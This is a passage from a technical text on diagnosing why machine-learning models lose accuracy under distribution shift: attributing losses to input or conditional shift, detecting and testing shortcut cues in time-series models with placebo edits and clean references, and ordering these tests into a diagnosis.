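Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose cause they knew. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, leaving education out of the inputs. Its accuracy was 70 per cent in West Virginia and 61 per cent in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The conditional term was 6.3 points, with a standard error of about 1, while the two input terms were 0.8 and 1.4. Adding education to the inputs and retraining on West Virginia data alone raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 per cent.

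In another experiment, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or younger and tested it on the general population. The new-input term was 17.2 points and the other two were close to zero. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66 to 73 per cent. When the training data included all ages but had too many young people, the familiar-input term rose to 2.0 points and the new-input term fell to 5.2. Reweighting the existing data alone then raised accuracy from 69 to 80 per cent.

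These results support the method for tabular data with a known shift. The large conditional term here came from an input the researchers had left out, so a large term doesn't necessarily mean that the underlying process differs in the new place.

All of this requires labels from the test period. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) aims to estimate, without current labels, how much performance would be regained by repairing each known fault in the data. This would help a plant decide which sensor to fix first.

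### Attributing loss to properties of a time series

A domain classifier that receives whole windows may find the shared ones without revealing what makes the others different. Liu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Going Beyond Static*, developed Time-Series Shift Attribution to link the loss to properties that a person can interpret. They summarise each series with measures such as these:

- its mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation, trend and dominant frequency
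- its short-term variability, which is the standard deviation of the differences between successive readings
- its number of breakout points, which are unusually large readings
- its number of change points, where the mean or variance shifts abruptly

A further measure records how much the relations between the series vary over time. Fixed attributes, such as a patient's age, complete the list.

The properties can help only if they are related to the model's errors. Liu and colleagues check this by training a second model to predict the errors from the properties, and call its lowest achievable error the sufficiency measure. With squared error, the natural baseline is to always predict the first model's error rate, e, which gives an error of e(1 − e). For the press detector's autumn error rate of 24 per cent, that is 0.18. If the second model can't beat this baseline, the properties can't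 explain which windows the detector gets wrong.

For a property S, let Z be all the other properties. The attribution score is

Attr(S) = E[L_Q(Z) − L_P(Z)]

where L_P(Z) and L_Q(Z) are the average losses in training and test among cases with the same Z, and the average runs over the pooled data. The score is the rise in loss that remains when everything except S is held equal. It therefore includes both a change in S and a change in the relation of the answer to the inputs. With no property left out, it measures only the change in loss at fixed properties, much like the conditional term above.

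The scores need not add up to the total loss of performance. Suppose the inputs stay the same but the error rises by 10 points on every kind of window. Holding the other properties equal removes none of this rise, so every property gets a score of 10. An engineer should compare each score with the score when every property is held equal, because only the excess suggests that the property matters.

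### The doubly robust estimator

Liu and colleagues estimate the score with three models. Two of them, μ_P and μ_Q, predict the loss from Z in training and in test, and a domain classifier estimates π, the probability that a case with properties Z comes from the test data. With n cases in total, the estimate is

(1/n) · [Σ_all (μ_Q − μ_P) + Σ_test (ℓ − μ_Q)/π − Σ_training (ℓ − μ_P)/(1 − π)]

where ℓ is the actual loss on a case. The first sum compares the predicted losses, and the other two correct them with the actual ones.

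Suppose a pool has 100 spring and 100 autumn windows with the same properties, so π is 0.5. Their average losses are 0.10 and 0.12, so the true difference is 0.02. If μ_P is right but μ_Q is 0.20, the loss models predict a difference of 0.10. The average correction for an autumn window is (0.12 − 0.20)/0.5 = −0.16. Autumn windows make up half the pool, so the correction lowers the estimate by 0.08, to 0.02. If both loss models are right, the corrections average zero, and an error in π does not bias the estimate. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is still correct when either the loss models or the domain classifier is wrong. But if both are wrong, with μ_Q at 0.20 and π estimated at 0.8, the estimate is 0.05, more than twice the true value.

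The estimator also needs overlap, meaning that every combination of the other properties must be possible in both datasets. Otherwise π reaches 0 or 1 and the formula divides by zero. Liu and colleagues therefore drop cases whose π is extremely close to 0 or 1, but this can discard the cases that matter. In the three-regime example, if regime is among the properties held equal, the rule drops A and C, leaving only B's rise of 0.02, although C causes most of the loss.

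### Three shifts in intensive care

Liu and colleagues tried the method on hospital records with 53 hourly series and nine fixed attributes per patient. They trained a Transformer on 24-hour stretches to predict death in the first two cases below and ventilator use in the third. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the two outcomes, so the rarer outcome counts as much as the common one.

| Case | Training data | Test data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
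|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Patients with an average age of 57 | New patients with an average age of 77 | 87.7% → 73.8% | 72.5% → 63.7% |
| Time before outcome | Last 24 hours | First 24 hours | 90.0% → 76.2% | 64.1% → 39.3% |
| Ventilation | First 24 hours | Second 24 hours of new patients | 93.7% → 81.3% | 62.4% → 52.3% |

In the age case, age correctly got the highest attribution score. However, the validation data came from the same patients as the training data, at different times, so they can't show overfitting to individual patients. The fall of 13.9 points may therefore include some effect of this overfitting as well as the effect of age.

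The team then used the scores to choose a repair. Fine-tuning the model on half of the test patients gave an accuracy of 77.0 per cent on the other half. Adding those patients to the training data and reweighting by age gave 83.9 per cent. Reweighting the same combined data by earlier time in intensive care gave 84.3 per cent, although the researchers had created the shift by age. Without a model trained on the combined data with no reweighting, the gain can't be attributed to the property that the method picked.

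The comparison of last and first hours has a better baseline because its validation and test sets contain the same patients, none of whom were in the training set, so only the hours differ between them. The trend in Braden Activity, a nursing rating of how much a patient moves about, scored highest. In ten randomly chosen patients, this rating often changed during the last day but was mostly flat on the first, when staff may not have recorded changes. The shift could therefore be in the patients, in the record-keeping or in both.

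In the ventilation case, the ten highest scores all went to properties of the series, such as breakout points in the platelet count, rather than to fixed attributes like age. Liu and colleagues checked this by testing the model on the new patients' first 24 hours, which matched the training hours. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points instead of 12.4, so nearly all of the loss came from the change of day rather than the new patients. This comparison is stronger evidence than the scores because it doesn't depend on the loss models, the domain classifier or the choice of properties. The equivalent for the press is to test the detector on new parts at the spring speeds before attributing the loss to them.

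### Finding the subgroups that decay most

An average fall of 2 points could mean that a tenth of the windows lost 20 points and the rest lost nothing. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, search for such subgroups with a framework called SHIFT. The user chooses the smallest subgroup worth considering and the largest acceptable loss. SHIFT then tests whether any subgroup of at least that size has lost more than this through input shift, and runs a separate test for conditional shift. It uses one part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and another to test it, so that the search doesn't exaggerate the statistical significance of the result.

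If a test finds such a subgroup, SHIFT checks whether a change in only a few variables could explain the loss. The null hypothesis is that it does, and SHIFT flags the variables when it fails to reject this hypothesis. SHIFT can therefore flag variables either because a change in them explains the loss well or because there are too few data to rule that out.

In one example, Singh and colleagues took a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly and moved it from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. Its average accuracy fell by 6.1 points. SHIFT found a subgroup, 42 per cent of the new hospital's patients, in which accuracy fell by 15.4 points. It flagged the number of emergency visits for both input shift and conditional shift. The team then found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected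 the difference, SHIFT no longer found a significant subgroup loss from input shift. A recalibrated sensor on a press could produce the same pattern, and an engineer could confirm the cause by inspecting the sensor.

SHIFT can also miss real losses. In one simulation with 8,000 examples from each side, it detected a harmful conditional shift in a subgroup only 56 per cent of the time, though the alternatives did worse. SHIFT is designed mainly for tabular data, as is the method in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025), which links conditional shift to a small set of variables. To use either method on time series, an engineer would first have to reduce each window to properties like those Liu and colleagues use.

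### Why attribution cannot identify a shortcut

A shortcut can produce a large conditional term or a large input term, so a large conditional term doesn't prove that the process changed, nor a large input term that the model harmlessly lacked data. For example, when the intended evidence fully determines the answer, a break in the link between the shortcut cue and the answer is purely an input shift.

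Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a model can rely on a shortcut cue even when another input always gives the right answer. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input always gave the right answer, another was a cue ten times as large that matched the answer 90 per cent of the time, and the rest were noise. In the test data, the cue matched the answer only 10 per cent of the time. The classifier reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data but less than 40 per cent on the test data.

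This failure also involves overfitting. The classifier correctly labelled the training examples with a misleading cue by fitting their noise. On new examples, it was right about 90 per cent of the time when the cue agreed with the answer and about 30 per cent of the time when it didn't. Its accuracy on a held-out set from the same period would have been about 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84 per cent. Of the roughly 64 points lost between training and test, about 16 would count as overfitting and 48 as the effect of the shift.

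The result of a decomposition depends on how the engineer describes the window. Suppose the force curve determines whether a part is faulty, half the parts are faulty, and the detector uses only speed. Speed agrees with the right answer in 95 per cent of spring windows and 75 per cent of autumn windows, so the error rises from 5 to 25 per cent. If the engineer uses complete windows, the conditional term is zero, because in both seasons the detector is always right on slow faulty runs and always wrong on slow sound ones. If the engineer uses speed alone, both input terms are zero, because half the runs are slow in each season. The whole loss then appears as conditional shift, because the error on slow runs has risen from 5 to 25 per cent.

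The table compares this shortcut with two other causes of the same rise. In one, the detector uses the force curve but the plant changes its definition of a fault, which raises the error equally on every kind of window. In the other, the detector also uses the curve but misjudges every window with strong vibration. Its internal features don't register the vibration, and the share of such windows increases from 5 to 25 per cent. Each cell gives the familiar-input, conditional and new-input terms in points.

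| Cause of the rise | Complete windows | Detector's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Speed agrees with the answer less often | 4, 0, 16 | 0, 20, 0 |
| The plant redefines a fault | 0, 20, 0 | 0, 20, 0 |
| Strong vibration becomes more common | 4, 0, 16 | 0, 20, 0 |

With the detector's own features, all three causes look like conditional shift. With complete windows, the engineer can tell the new definition from the other two causes, but can't tell the shortcut from the vibration, even by combining both results.

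Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, explain why the description matters. If a model reduces each input x to features φ(x), then the probability of an answer given the features z is

Q(Y | z) = ∫ P(Y | x) q(x) dx / ∫ q(x) dx

where both integrals cover all inputs with φ(x) = z. This is an average over different inputs that look identical to the model. When their frequencies change, the average can change too, even though P(Y | x) stays the same for every input. In general, only features that preserve all the information in the input are safe from this.

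Their example has two variables, each between −1 and 1, and the label depends only on whether the second is positive. The two variables always have opposite signs in training and the same sign in the test. A rule based on either variable can therefore be perfect in training, but in the test the rule based on the first is always wrong, while the rule based on the second is still always right. Each variable taken alone has the same distribution in both datasets, so we can't tell from the training labels and the unlabelled test inputs which rule will fail. The loss of performance can't be decomposed using both variables together, because no pair of values occurs in both datasets.

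The problem also arises outside neural networks. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that dropping some inputs can turn an input shift into a conditional one, as leaving out education did in the census experiment. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) include a term for this effect in their error bound for models that use learned features to correct for input shift. Summaries such as trend and variability also discard information, so Liu and colleagues' attribution scores have the same limitation.

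*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats shortcuts as only a possible source of performance loss under shift. To distinguish the cases in the first and third rows of the table, the engineer has to change the speed in a window without changing the force curve, and check whether the detector's output changes.

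## Testing whether the model relies on a shortcut

To test for a shortcut, an engineer first needs a suspected cue. Cues in time series include a spike at a fixed point, an added frequency, machine speed, the pattern of missing readings and, in forecasting, the last observed value.

### How a network comes to prefer a cue

Most classifiers learn by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. In a two-class task, the gradient from each training example with respect to the network's logit has magnitude 1 − p. Early in training, p is about 0.5. If a cue soon raises p to 0.98, the gradient shrinks from 0.5 to 0.02, which leaves little signal for learning the force curve. A cue that the network learns quickly can therefore keep it from learning better evidence that takes longer.

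A model can learn a shortcut from a single reading in each series. In an experiment published in October 2025, Ibarra and colleagues added a small spike to the first reading of every training series in one of two classes, left the test data unchanged, and trained ResNet18, a convolutional network. On GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, test accuracy fell from 90 to 49 per cent. A network that relied only on the spike would score about the same, because it would assign every test series to the other class, and the two classes are about equally common. Of the 40 datasets they tried, at least 24 were clearly affected.

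A model can use a frequency as a cue even if it isn't tied to any point in time. Kraus and colleagues added a faint sine wave to whole training series, with a different frequency for each class. On FordA, the FCN had a balanced accuracy of 0.73 on test data without the wave, compared with 0.91 for the clean reference. The wave can be small because a convolutional filter can combine the evidence from every reading. In a series of 500 readings with independent noise, a wave with an amplitude of a tenth of the noise's standard deviation stands out by 1.6 standard deviations after a filter combines all the readings. On a press, the hum of a motor could become such a cue if the motor ran only while operators recorded faulty parts.

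### Production speed in the press data

The default version of P2S, the press dataset that Kraus and colleagues recorded, contains a naturally occurring cue. Its normal and defective training runs have different speeds, so the network can separate them by speed alone.

Kraus and colleagues trained FCN five times on these data. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.66 on test data without the link between speed and defects, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The same network reached 0.95 when trained on runs of equal speed. The standard deviation over the five trainings was 0.14 when the training data contained the link and 0.01 when they didn't, which suggests that the random initialization affected how much the network relied on speed. Some of the 0.29 difference in accuracy may instead arise because a model trained on runs of equal speed doesn't have to cope with variation in speed while it learns.

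### The pattern of missing readings

In hospital records, the pattern of missing readings partly reflects how worried the staff are. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Those with life-threatening disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* notes that the time of day when staff order a test predicts death, sometimes better than the test result does.

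A network can read the sampling pattern directly, but it has to combine many noisy measurements to judge a patient's condition. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is a likely reason models come to prefer the pattern, in *Domain Generalization under Sampling Pattern Shifts in Irregular Time Series*.

The timing and frequency of measurements can be useful evidence while staff habits stay the same. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at one hospital. Adding these features lowered the log loss by 0.0056 for later patients at the same hospital, but had no clear effect at 204 other hospitals (change of +0.0011, 95 per cent interval −0.0009 to +0.0036). When Pike trained on data from many hospitals, the same features also helped at the original hospital. Whether the pattern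 transfers may therefore depend on how varied the training data are.

*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) argues for modelling the observation process together with the outcome, because this can make a model easier to transfer.

### The last value in forecasting

Kraus and colleagues planted an obvious cue in forecasting data by copying the values to be forecast into the input of some training windows. A forecaster in real use would never receive such copies. On the Energy dataset, the TiDE model's mean squared error on test data without the copies rose from 0.26 to 1.19.

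The last value is harder to classify, because it is always available and often a good forecast. Let σ² be the variance of a stationary series and ρ the correlation between readings h steps apart. The mean squared errors of three simple forecasts are then:

- always forecasting the mean: σ²
- repeating the last value: 2σ²(1 − ρ)
- the best linear forecast from the last value: σ²(1 − ρ²)

Predicting that the last value will repeat gives a lower mean squared error than predicting the mean when the autocorrelation ρ between the last value and the target exceeds 0.5. At ρ = 0.999, that error is only 0.2 per cent of the variance, so a network that copies the last value has almost no error left to reduce.

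Zhou, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Context Routing Help?*, found that across 27 public datasets, as expected, repeating the last value beat predicting the mean by 42 to 95 per cent wherever ρ was above 0.8 and did worse wherever ρ was below 0.3. On share prices with ρ = 0.999, repeating the last value had a mean squared error of 0.000088, against 0.000091 for MoME, a model with 14.3 billion parameters that also takes news as input. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) likewise found no network that meaningfully beat repeating the last value on daily closes of the S&P 500.

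Copying the last value becomes a shortcut when it keeps a model from using other evidence that would improve the forecast. Zhou and colleagues tested this by adding the last value to MoME's output during training on three datasets where accompanying text helped. On US health data, text reduced the error by 63 per cent without this addition and by 14 per cent with it. The reduction fell from 34 to 3 per cent on the second dataset and from 24 to 2 per cent on the third.

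These figures exaggerate the effect. On the health data, adding the last value also raised the model's error from 0.33 to 1.09, because the raw value was a badly scaled starting point. With the best scaling, the benefit of text still fell substantially, from 63 to 36 per cent.

A nearly flat forecast is not by itself a sign of a shortcut. In *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) found such forecasts for the hourly returns of 1,000 US shares, but mostly not for trading volume in the same setting. They attribute the flat forecasts partly to how little of the variation in returns is predictable. If a model can explain only 1 per cent of the variance in returns, its best forecasts have a standard deviation one-tenth that of the returns.

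### Finding a cue with attribution maps

An engineer who doesn't know which cue to test can start with an attribution map, which scores how much each reading contributed to the output. Kraus and colleagues used integrated gradients. For a model f, a window x and a baseline window b, often all zeros, the score of reading t is

e_t = (x_t − b_t) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_t dα

The integral averages the model's sensitivity to the reading along a straight path from the baseline to the window. If f = 3x₁ + x₂, the baseline is zero, and the readings are 2 and 4, the scores are 6 and 4, which add up to the output of 10. Kraus and colleagues dropped the sign of x_t − b_t, because a negative reading would otherwise flip the sign of the score. They took the Fourier transform of the scores to look for a frequency cue.

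On P2S, the map highlighted two regions in the middle of the force curve that should not affect the classification. After the team trained the network to ignore them, the map still highlighted irrelevant regions. A single map may therefore not show every cue a model can use.

A map also doesn't show which property of a region matters. If speed and tool wear both change the middle of the curve, the map may look the same whichever one the detector uses.

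Bolaños and colleagues tried to name cues as well as locate them. They hid 100-millisecond segments of each sound clip to find the ones that mattered most to the classifier, and had six audio-language models describe the clip with only those segments audible. They then used a language model to find recurring descriptions. The classifiers had learned four of the five planted cues, and the method named three of them: laughter, male speech and female speech (as "speaking"). It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound". It did not name the fifth, a clock, which the dog classifier had not learned to use. It also did not report a planted cue for any clean reference model.

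### The SAG score

Ibarra and colleagues developed a score for point cues that needs only the trained model and its training data. For each time t and class c, they average the gradient of the loss L over the n_c training series in the class, and take the absolute value:

δ_t,c = |(1/n_c) Σ ∂L/∂x_t|

The Shortcut Aggregate Gradient score, or SAG, is the largest of these values divided by their sum:

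SAG(c) = max_t δ_t,c / Σ_t δ_t,c

At a spike that the network relies on, the gradients tend to have the same sign in every series, so averaging doesn't cancel them. At other time points they partly cancel. If the averages at four time points are 6, 1, 1 and 2, the score is 6/(6 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 0.6.

With an alarm threshold of 0.15, the score raised no false alarms on 24 clean datasets. After Ibarra and colleagues added the spike, it correctly flagged the altered class in 19 of the 24. In four of the altered datasets it also flagged the class without the spike, and in one of these, a dataset of share prices, the class without the spike had the higher score.

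The results are less certain than they look. The evaluation used only the 24 datasets on which the spike had clearly done harm and left out the other 16, so it doesn't show how often the score would flag a cue that does little damage. Ibarra and colleagues also report the threshold's performance on the same datasets they used to illustrate how well it separates the scores. The highest clean score was 0.146 and the lowest correctly flagged one was 0.175, so the threshold of 0.15 falls in a narrow gap that may not exist in other data. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, results from 24 datasets would be consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 12 per cent and a detection rate of roughly 60 to 90 per cent.

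The score also depends on the length of the series. With m readings, its minimum is 1/m, which occurs when every reading has the same average gradient.

| Dataset | Readings per series | Lowest possible score | Highest clean score | Score of the spiked class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItalyPowerDemand | 24 | 0.042 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| GunPoint | 150 | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.218 |
| DodgerLoopWeekend | 288 | 0.003 | 0.067 | 0.025 |
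| WormsTwoClass | 900 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.300 |

The shortest series came close to a false alarm without any spike. Multiplying each score by the series length does not solve this, because ItalyPowerDemand would score 6 with the spike, while BeetleFly, which has 512 readings per series, would score 34 without one. An engineer should therefore set the threshold using other clean data of similar length. SAG is also unsuitable for a frequency cue, because the cue's effect is spread over the whole series.

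### A model given only the cue

The weakest test of a candidate shortcut is to train a model on that cue alone, which for the press could be a classifier that receives only the speed. If the classifier does no better than chance on held-out spring runs, speed by itself does not predict faults and is an unlikely shortcut. If it is right 90 per cent of the time in spring and 55 per cent in autumn, a detector that relied on speed would be much less accurate in autumn, but the engineer's detector may not rely on it.

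In forecasting, comparing a model with a baseline that repeats the last value helps separate what the model has learned from what it gets by carrying that value forward. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026) uses this baseline as the minimum standard for forecasts of hourly smoke pollution. For hospital records, Kim and colleagues trained a model only on which measurements were present, not on their values. It predicted deaths much better than chance, but its predictions were much weaker in regions absent from training.

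A related test checks whether the detector's internal features contain the cue. The engineer freezes the network and trains a small model to predict the speed from those features. If the small model succeeds, the features contain the speed, but the detector may not use it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, showed this with chest X-rays. They compared models whose features predicted a patient's age equally well, to within about nine years. Performance varied by 47 per cent per decade of age in models trained on data where age and disease were strongly linked, compared with 1.6 per cent in models trained on balanced data. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical images, combines this kind of test with other checks, including fairness measures.

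### Changing the cue in held-out data

A stronger test changes the cue in held-out windows without changing the detector. The engineer can delete a spike to check whether the detector's predictions depend on it, or move the spike to check whether its position matters. The engineer can also swap the cue between windows at random, so that it occurs as often as before but no longer predicts the label. If half the parts are faulty, the accuracy of a detector that uses only the cue will then fall to 50%, while that of a detector that ignores the cue will stay the same.

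Production speed is difficult to edit in a recording, because stretching a force curve in time changes its duration but not the friction and other forces that also depend on speed. The engineer would need real recordings of both good and faulty parts at each speed.

Sometimes it is easier to exclude the cases in which a cue could help. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) predicted complications from blood tests. Staff may order tests because they already suspect a complication, so the team also evaluated the model after excluding events recorded in the first 90 days after the tests. They measured the probability that the model ranked a patient who later had the complication above one who didn't. This probability fell by 0.062 for bacterial infections but hardly changed for deaths (0.697 to 0.696). The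 drop for infections partly reflects the loss of patients with recurrent infections, so it doesn't prove that the model relied on a shortcut.

### Placebo edits

Editing a window itself causes distribution shift, so a detector may fail on the edited window simply because it looks unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues' experiments show how large this effect can be. They took smartphone recordings of six activities, such as walking, and kept a random 25 of the 128 time steps in each. A convolutional network trained on these data was 80 per cent accurate on new recordings sampled the same way.

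With the same share of readings in the test data, accuracy still varied with the sampling pattern. It was 81 per cent when the readings were evenly spaced, 61 per cent when they were concentrated near the end of the recording, and 54 per cent when some channels had many more readings than others. The pattern was unrelated to the activity during training, so the network could not have learned it as a shortcut. An engineer who tested for a shortcut by making the readings uneven across channels would have mistaken the drop in accuracy for evidence of one.

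A placebo edit can separate the effect of removing the cue from the effect of altering the window at all. It changes the window by the same amount as the cue edit, but away from the cue. Suppose the press detector is right on 96 per cent of held-out windows, 66 per cent after the engineer deletes a spike and 91 per cent after an equal change elsewhere. Accuracy falls by 30 points with the cue edit and 5 with the placebo, so about 25 points of the drop are specific to the spike. Repeating the placebo at 99 random positions gives a significance test. If none of the placebos lowers accuracy as much as the cue edit, the p-value is 1/100.

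| Cue | Edit | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Spike at the first reading | Replace it with a typical value | Change another reading by the same amount |
| Added frequency | Filter it out | Filter out another frequency of similar strength |
| Production speed | Use runs at another speed | Use other runs at the same speed |
| Pattern of missing readings | Delete readings to remove the pattern | Delete as many readings at random |
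| Last value | Replace it with an earlier reading | Change another recent reading by the same amount |

Two edits of the same size can still differ in how strange they look. The engineer can check this with a domain classifier, which should distinguish the placebo windows from the originals about as well as it distinguishes the cue-edited windows from the originals. A placebo can also reduce performance by altering the evidence the model is meant to use, so it is better to look at the whole range of placebo results than at one. The engineer can also test a clean reference model on both edits. If that model never learned the cue, the cue edit should reduce its performance no more than the placebo does.

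Pike used random deletion as a control. Deleting the last 12 hours of measurements raised the log loss more than deleting equally many at random. The difference was 0.007 for models that used only the patients' measurements and 0.032 for models that also used their timing and frequency. Some difference is expected because recent measurements are legitimate evidence about a patient, but the much larger one suggests that the models given timing and frequency relied heavily on the observation pattern.

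In another test, Pike removed readings at random, and the timing features lost their advantage. Retraining on similarly reduced data restored it, so the reduced records still contained useful timing information. The original model had learned to use that information only in fuller records.

### Cues that agree with, say nothing about or contradict the answer

A more informative test uses three sets of windows. The cue points to the right answer in the first set, gives no hint in the second and points to a wrong answer in the third. If the sets are otherwise equally difficult, a model that ignores the cue should do about equally well on all three, while a model that relies on it should do best on the first and worst on the third.

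Kim and colleagues built such a test by giving each of the six activities its own sampling pattern. In training, the pattern matched the activity 90 per cent of the time. The table gives the accuracy of three training methods, averaged over ten training runs. CORAL trains the model so that its internal features vary together in similar ways across training environments. PRISM, Kim and colleagues' own method, trains on several randomly thinned copies of each recording and learns from the one with the largest loss. The last column estimates accuracy on an ordinary held-out set by weighting the results for agreeing and contradicting patterns 9 to 1.

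| Training | Pattern agrees | Neutral | Pattern contradicts | Estimated held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.99% | 58.00% | 42.59% | 88.9% |
| CORAL | 97.76% | 54.54% | 34.89% | 91.5% |
| PRISM | 92.29% | 64.98% | 49.11% | 88.0% |

With ordinary training, accuracy is 51 points lower when the pattern contradicts the activity than when it agrees. The network has learned more than the pattern, because relying on the pattern alone would bring accuracy close to zero when the two contradict. On an ordinary held-out set, CORAL would rank first and PRISM last, the reverse of their order on the neutral and contradicting sets.

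The agreeing and contradicting sets use the same six patterns, so the patterns are equally familiar. But the contradicting combinations of pattern and activity were rare in training, so even a network that doesn't follow the pattern could misclassify some of them. The wrong activities a network predicts help to show whether it follows the pattern. The ordinary network misclassifies about 57 per cent of the contradicting recordings. If it spread these errors evenly over the five wrong activities, it would predict the one suggested by the pattern for about 11 per cent of these recordings. A much higher rate would indicate that it follows the pattern. Kim and colleagues found that this rate rose as they strengthened the link between pattern and activity in training.

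The engineer may already have some press runs in which speed points to the wrong answer. If speed points to the right answer in 95 per cent of 1,000 held-out windows, it points to the wrong one in the other 50. The engineer can test the model on those 50 without editing them, which avoids the objection about artificial inputs. However, accuracy measured on 50 windows has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, and more if several windows come from the same run.

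### Retraining without the cue

Comparing the detector with a clean reference is the strongest test because it shows both whether the detector uses the cue and whether it would have done better without it.

An engineer who can't remove the speed from the force curves can balance the data so that speed no longer predicts the answer. Suppose speed agrees with the answer in 950 of 1,000 training windows. The engineer can keep all 50 windows where it disagrees and 50 where it agrees, with both classes and both speeds equally common in each group. This breaks the link but discards 90 per cent of the data. As in the weekend traffic experiment, a fair comparison also needs a model trained on 100 windows chosen at random from the original 1,000.

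Brown and colleagues developed a version of this test, called ShorT, for cases where the suspected cue may also be legitimate evidence. A patient's age, for instance, can affect both the risk of a disease and the appearance of an X-ray. They trained the network to predict age as a second task and varied how strongly this task influenced the shared features. Depending on the setting, training either added information about age to the features or removed some of it. They used 25 strengths with five random starts each, which produced 125 models for each dataset.

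The test measures how well each model's features predict age and how much its error rates vary with age. If the error rates consistently become more equal as the features contain less information about age, the model is judged to use age as a shortcut. The test was run on models that detect fluid around the lungs, using the original data and two subsamples, one with a stronger link between age and the condition and one with that link removed.

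| Training data | Average age difference between patients with and without fluid | Rank correlation between error in predicting age and unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Link removed | Close to zero | +0.12 | 0.22 |

The correlation is negative when models that encode less information about age treat patients of different ages more equally. It was strongest where Brown and colleagues had strengthened the link and not significant where they had removed it, as expected if the test works. The test can show whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much harm it does, and it is reliable only if the second task widely varies how much information about age the models encode.

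The engineer could apply the same method to the press by adding speed prediction as a second task and measuring how the detector's error differs between slow and fast runs. An unequal error rate does not by itself show that the model relies on a shortcut. In a study of skin photographs, Brown and colleagues found that patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, that the model's features predicted age well, and that the model missed more acne in older patients. But changing how much age information the features contained had no significant effect on this inequality (p = 0.07). If the press gave a similar result, the engineer would have to consider other causes, such as faults that look different at high speed or less reliable labels at that speed.

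## Combining the tests into a diagnosis

Most of the tests described so far depend on the result of another, so the engineer should run them in a fixed order:

1. Split the spring data into blocks and compare the detector's accuracy on training and held-out windows, to rule out leakage and measure overfitting.
2. Compare the spring and autumn inputs to look for shift.
3. Label some autumn windows and check whether accuracy falls where the inputs changed.
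4. Change the suspected cue in held-out windows, alongside a placebo edit, to test whether the detector relies on it.
5. Retrain the detector without the cue, and test this clean reference on the held-out and autumn windows.

The held-out accuracy comes first because the later steps use it as their baseline, and leakage would inflate it and make the change of season look more harmful than it is. Looking for shift before testing cues leaves fewer cues to test, since a cue can cause a drop in accuracy only if its link with the answer has changed. Retraining comes last because it takes a lot of compute, and removing a cue that the detector never used may discard evidence without any benefit.

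Banks face a similar problem when a credit model gets worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes checking four causes in order: chance, a changed mix of products, input shift, and a decline in the model itself. The bank looks for causes only if a 95 per cent interval for the fall lies entirely beyond its tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, an interval from 13 to 22 per cent would start that search, while one from 4 to 22 per cent would only lead to more frequent monitoring. Wang argues that without a fixed order, a bank may overlook a failing model or overreact to a change in its business.

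Wang's procedure stops once one cause explains the fall in performance, which is risky if the model may have learned a shortcut. A shortcut can fail purely because the inputs shifted, as it did for the detector that used only speed. Wang's third step would then attribute the whole fall to the shift, and the bank would conclude that its borrowers had become harder to judge. An engineer who finds a harmful shift should therefore still test whether the model relies on a shortcut.

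### What each cause looks like

The table shows the results to expect from each cause, assuming all the models had similar amounts of training data. "Shortcut alone" means only the link between the cue and the answer has changed.

| Test | Overfitting | Shift alone | Shortcut alone | Shortcut and shift | Harder test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, training to held-out | Falls | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady |
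| Detector, held-out to test | Steady | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Inputs, spring against autumn | Alike | Usually differ | Differ only in the cue or what goes with it | Differ in other ways too | Usually differ |
| Cue edit on held-out windows | Same as placebo | Same as placebo | Worse than placebo | Worse than placebo | Same as placebo |
| Clean reference in test | Level with detector | Level with detector | Beats detector, matches its own held-out score | Beats detector, below its own held-out score | Level with detector |
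| Test-period model in test | Level with detector | Beats detector and reference | Level with reference | Beats detector and reference | Level with detector |

FordB shows the fourth pattern. The score of Kraus and colleagues' clean reference dropped there, and the same network scored another 13 points lower when trained with a planted cue.

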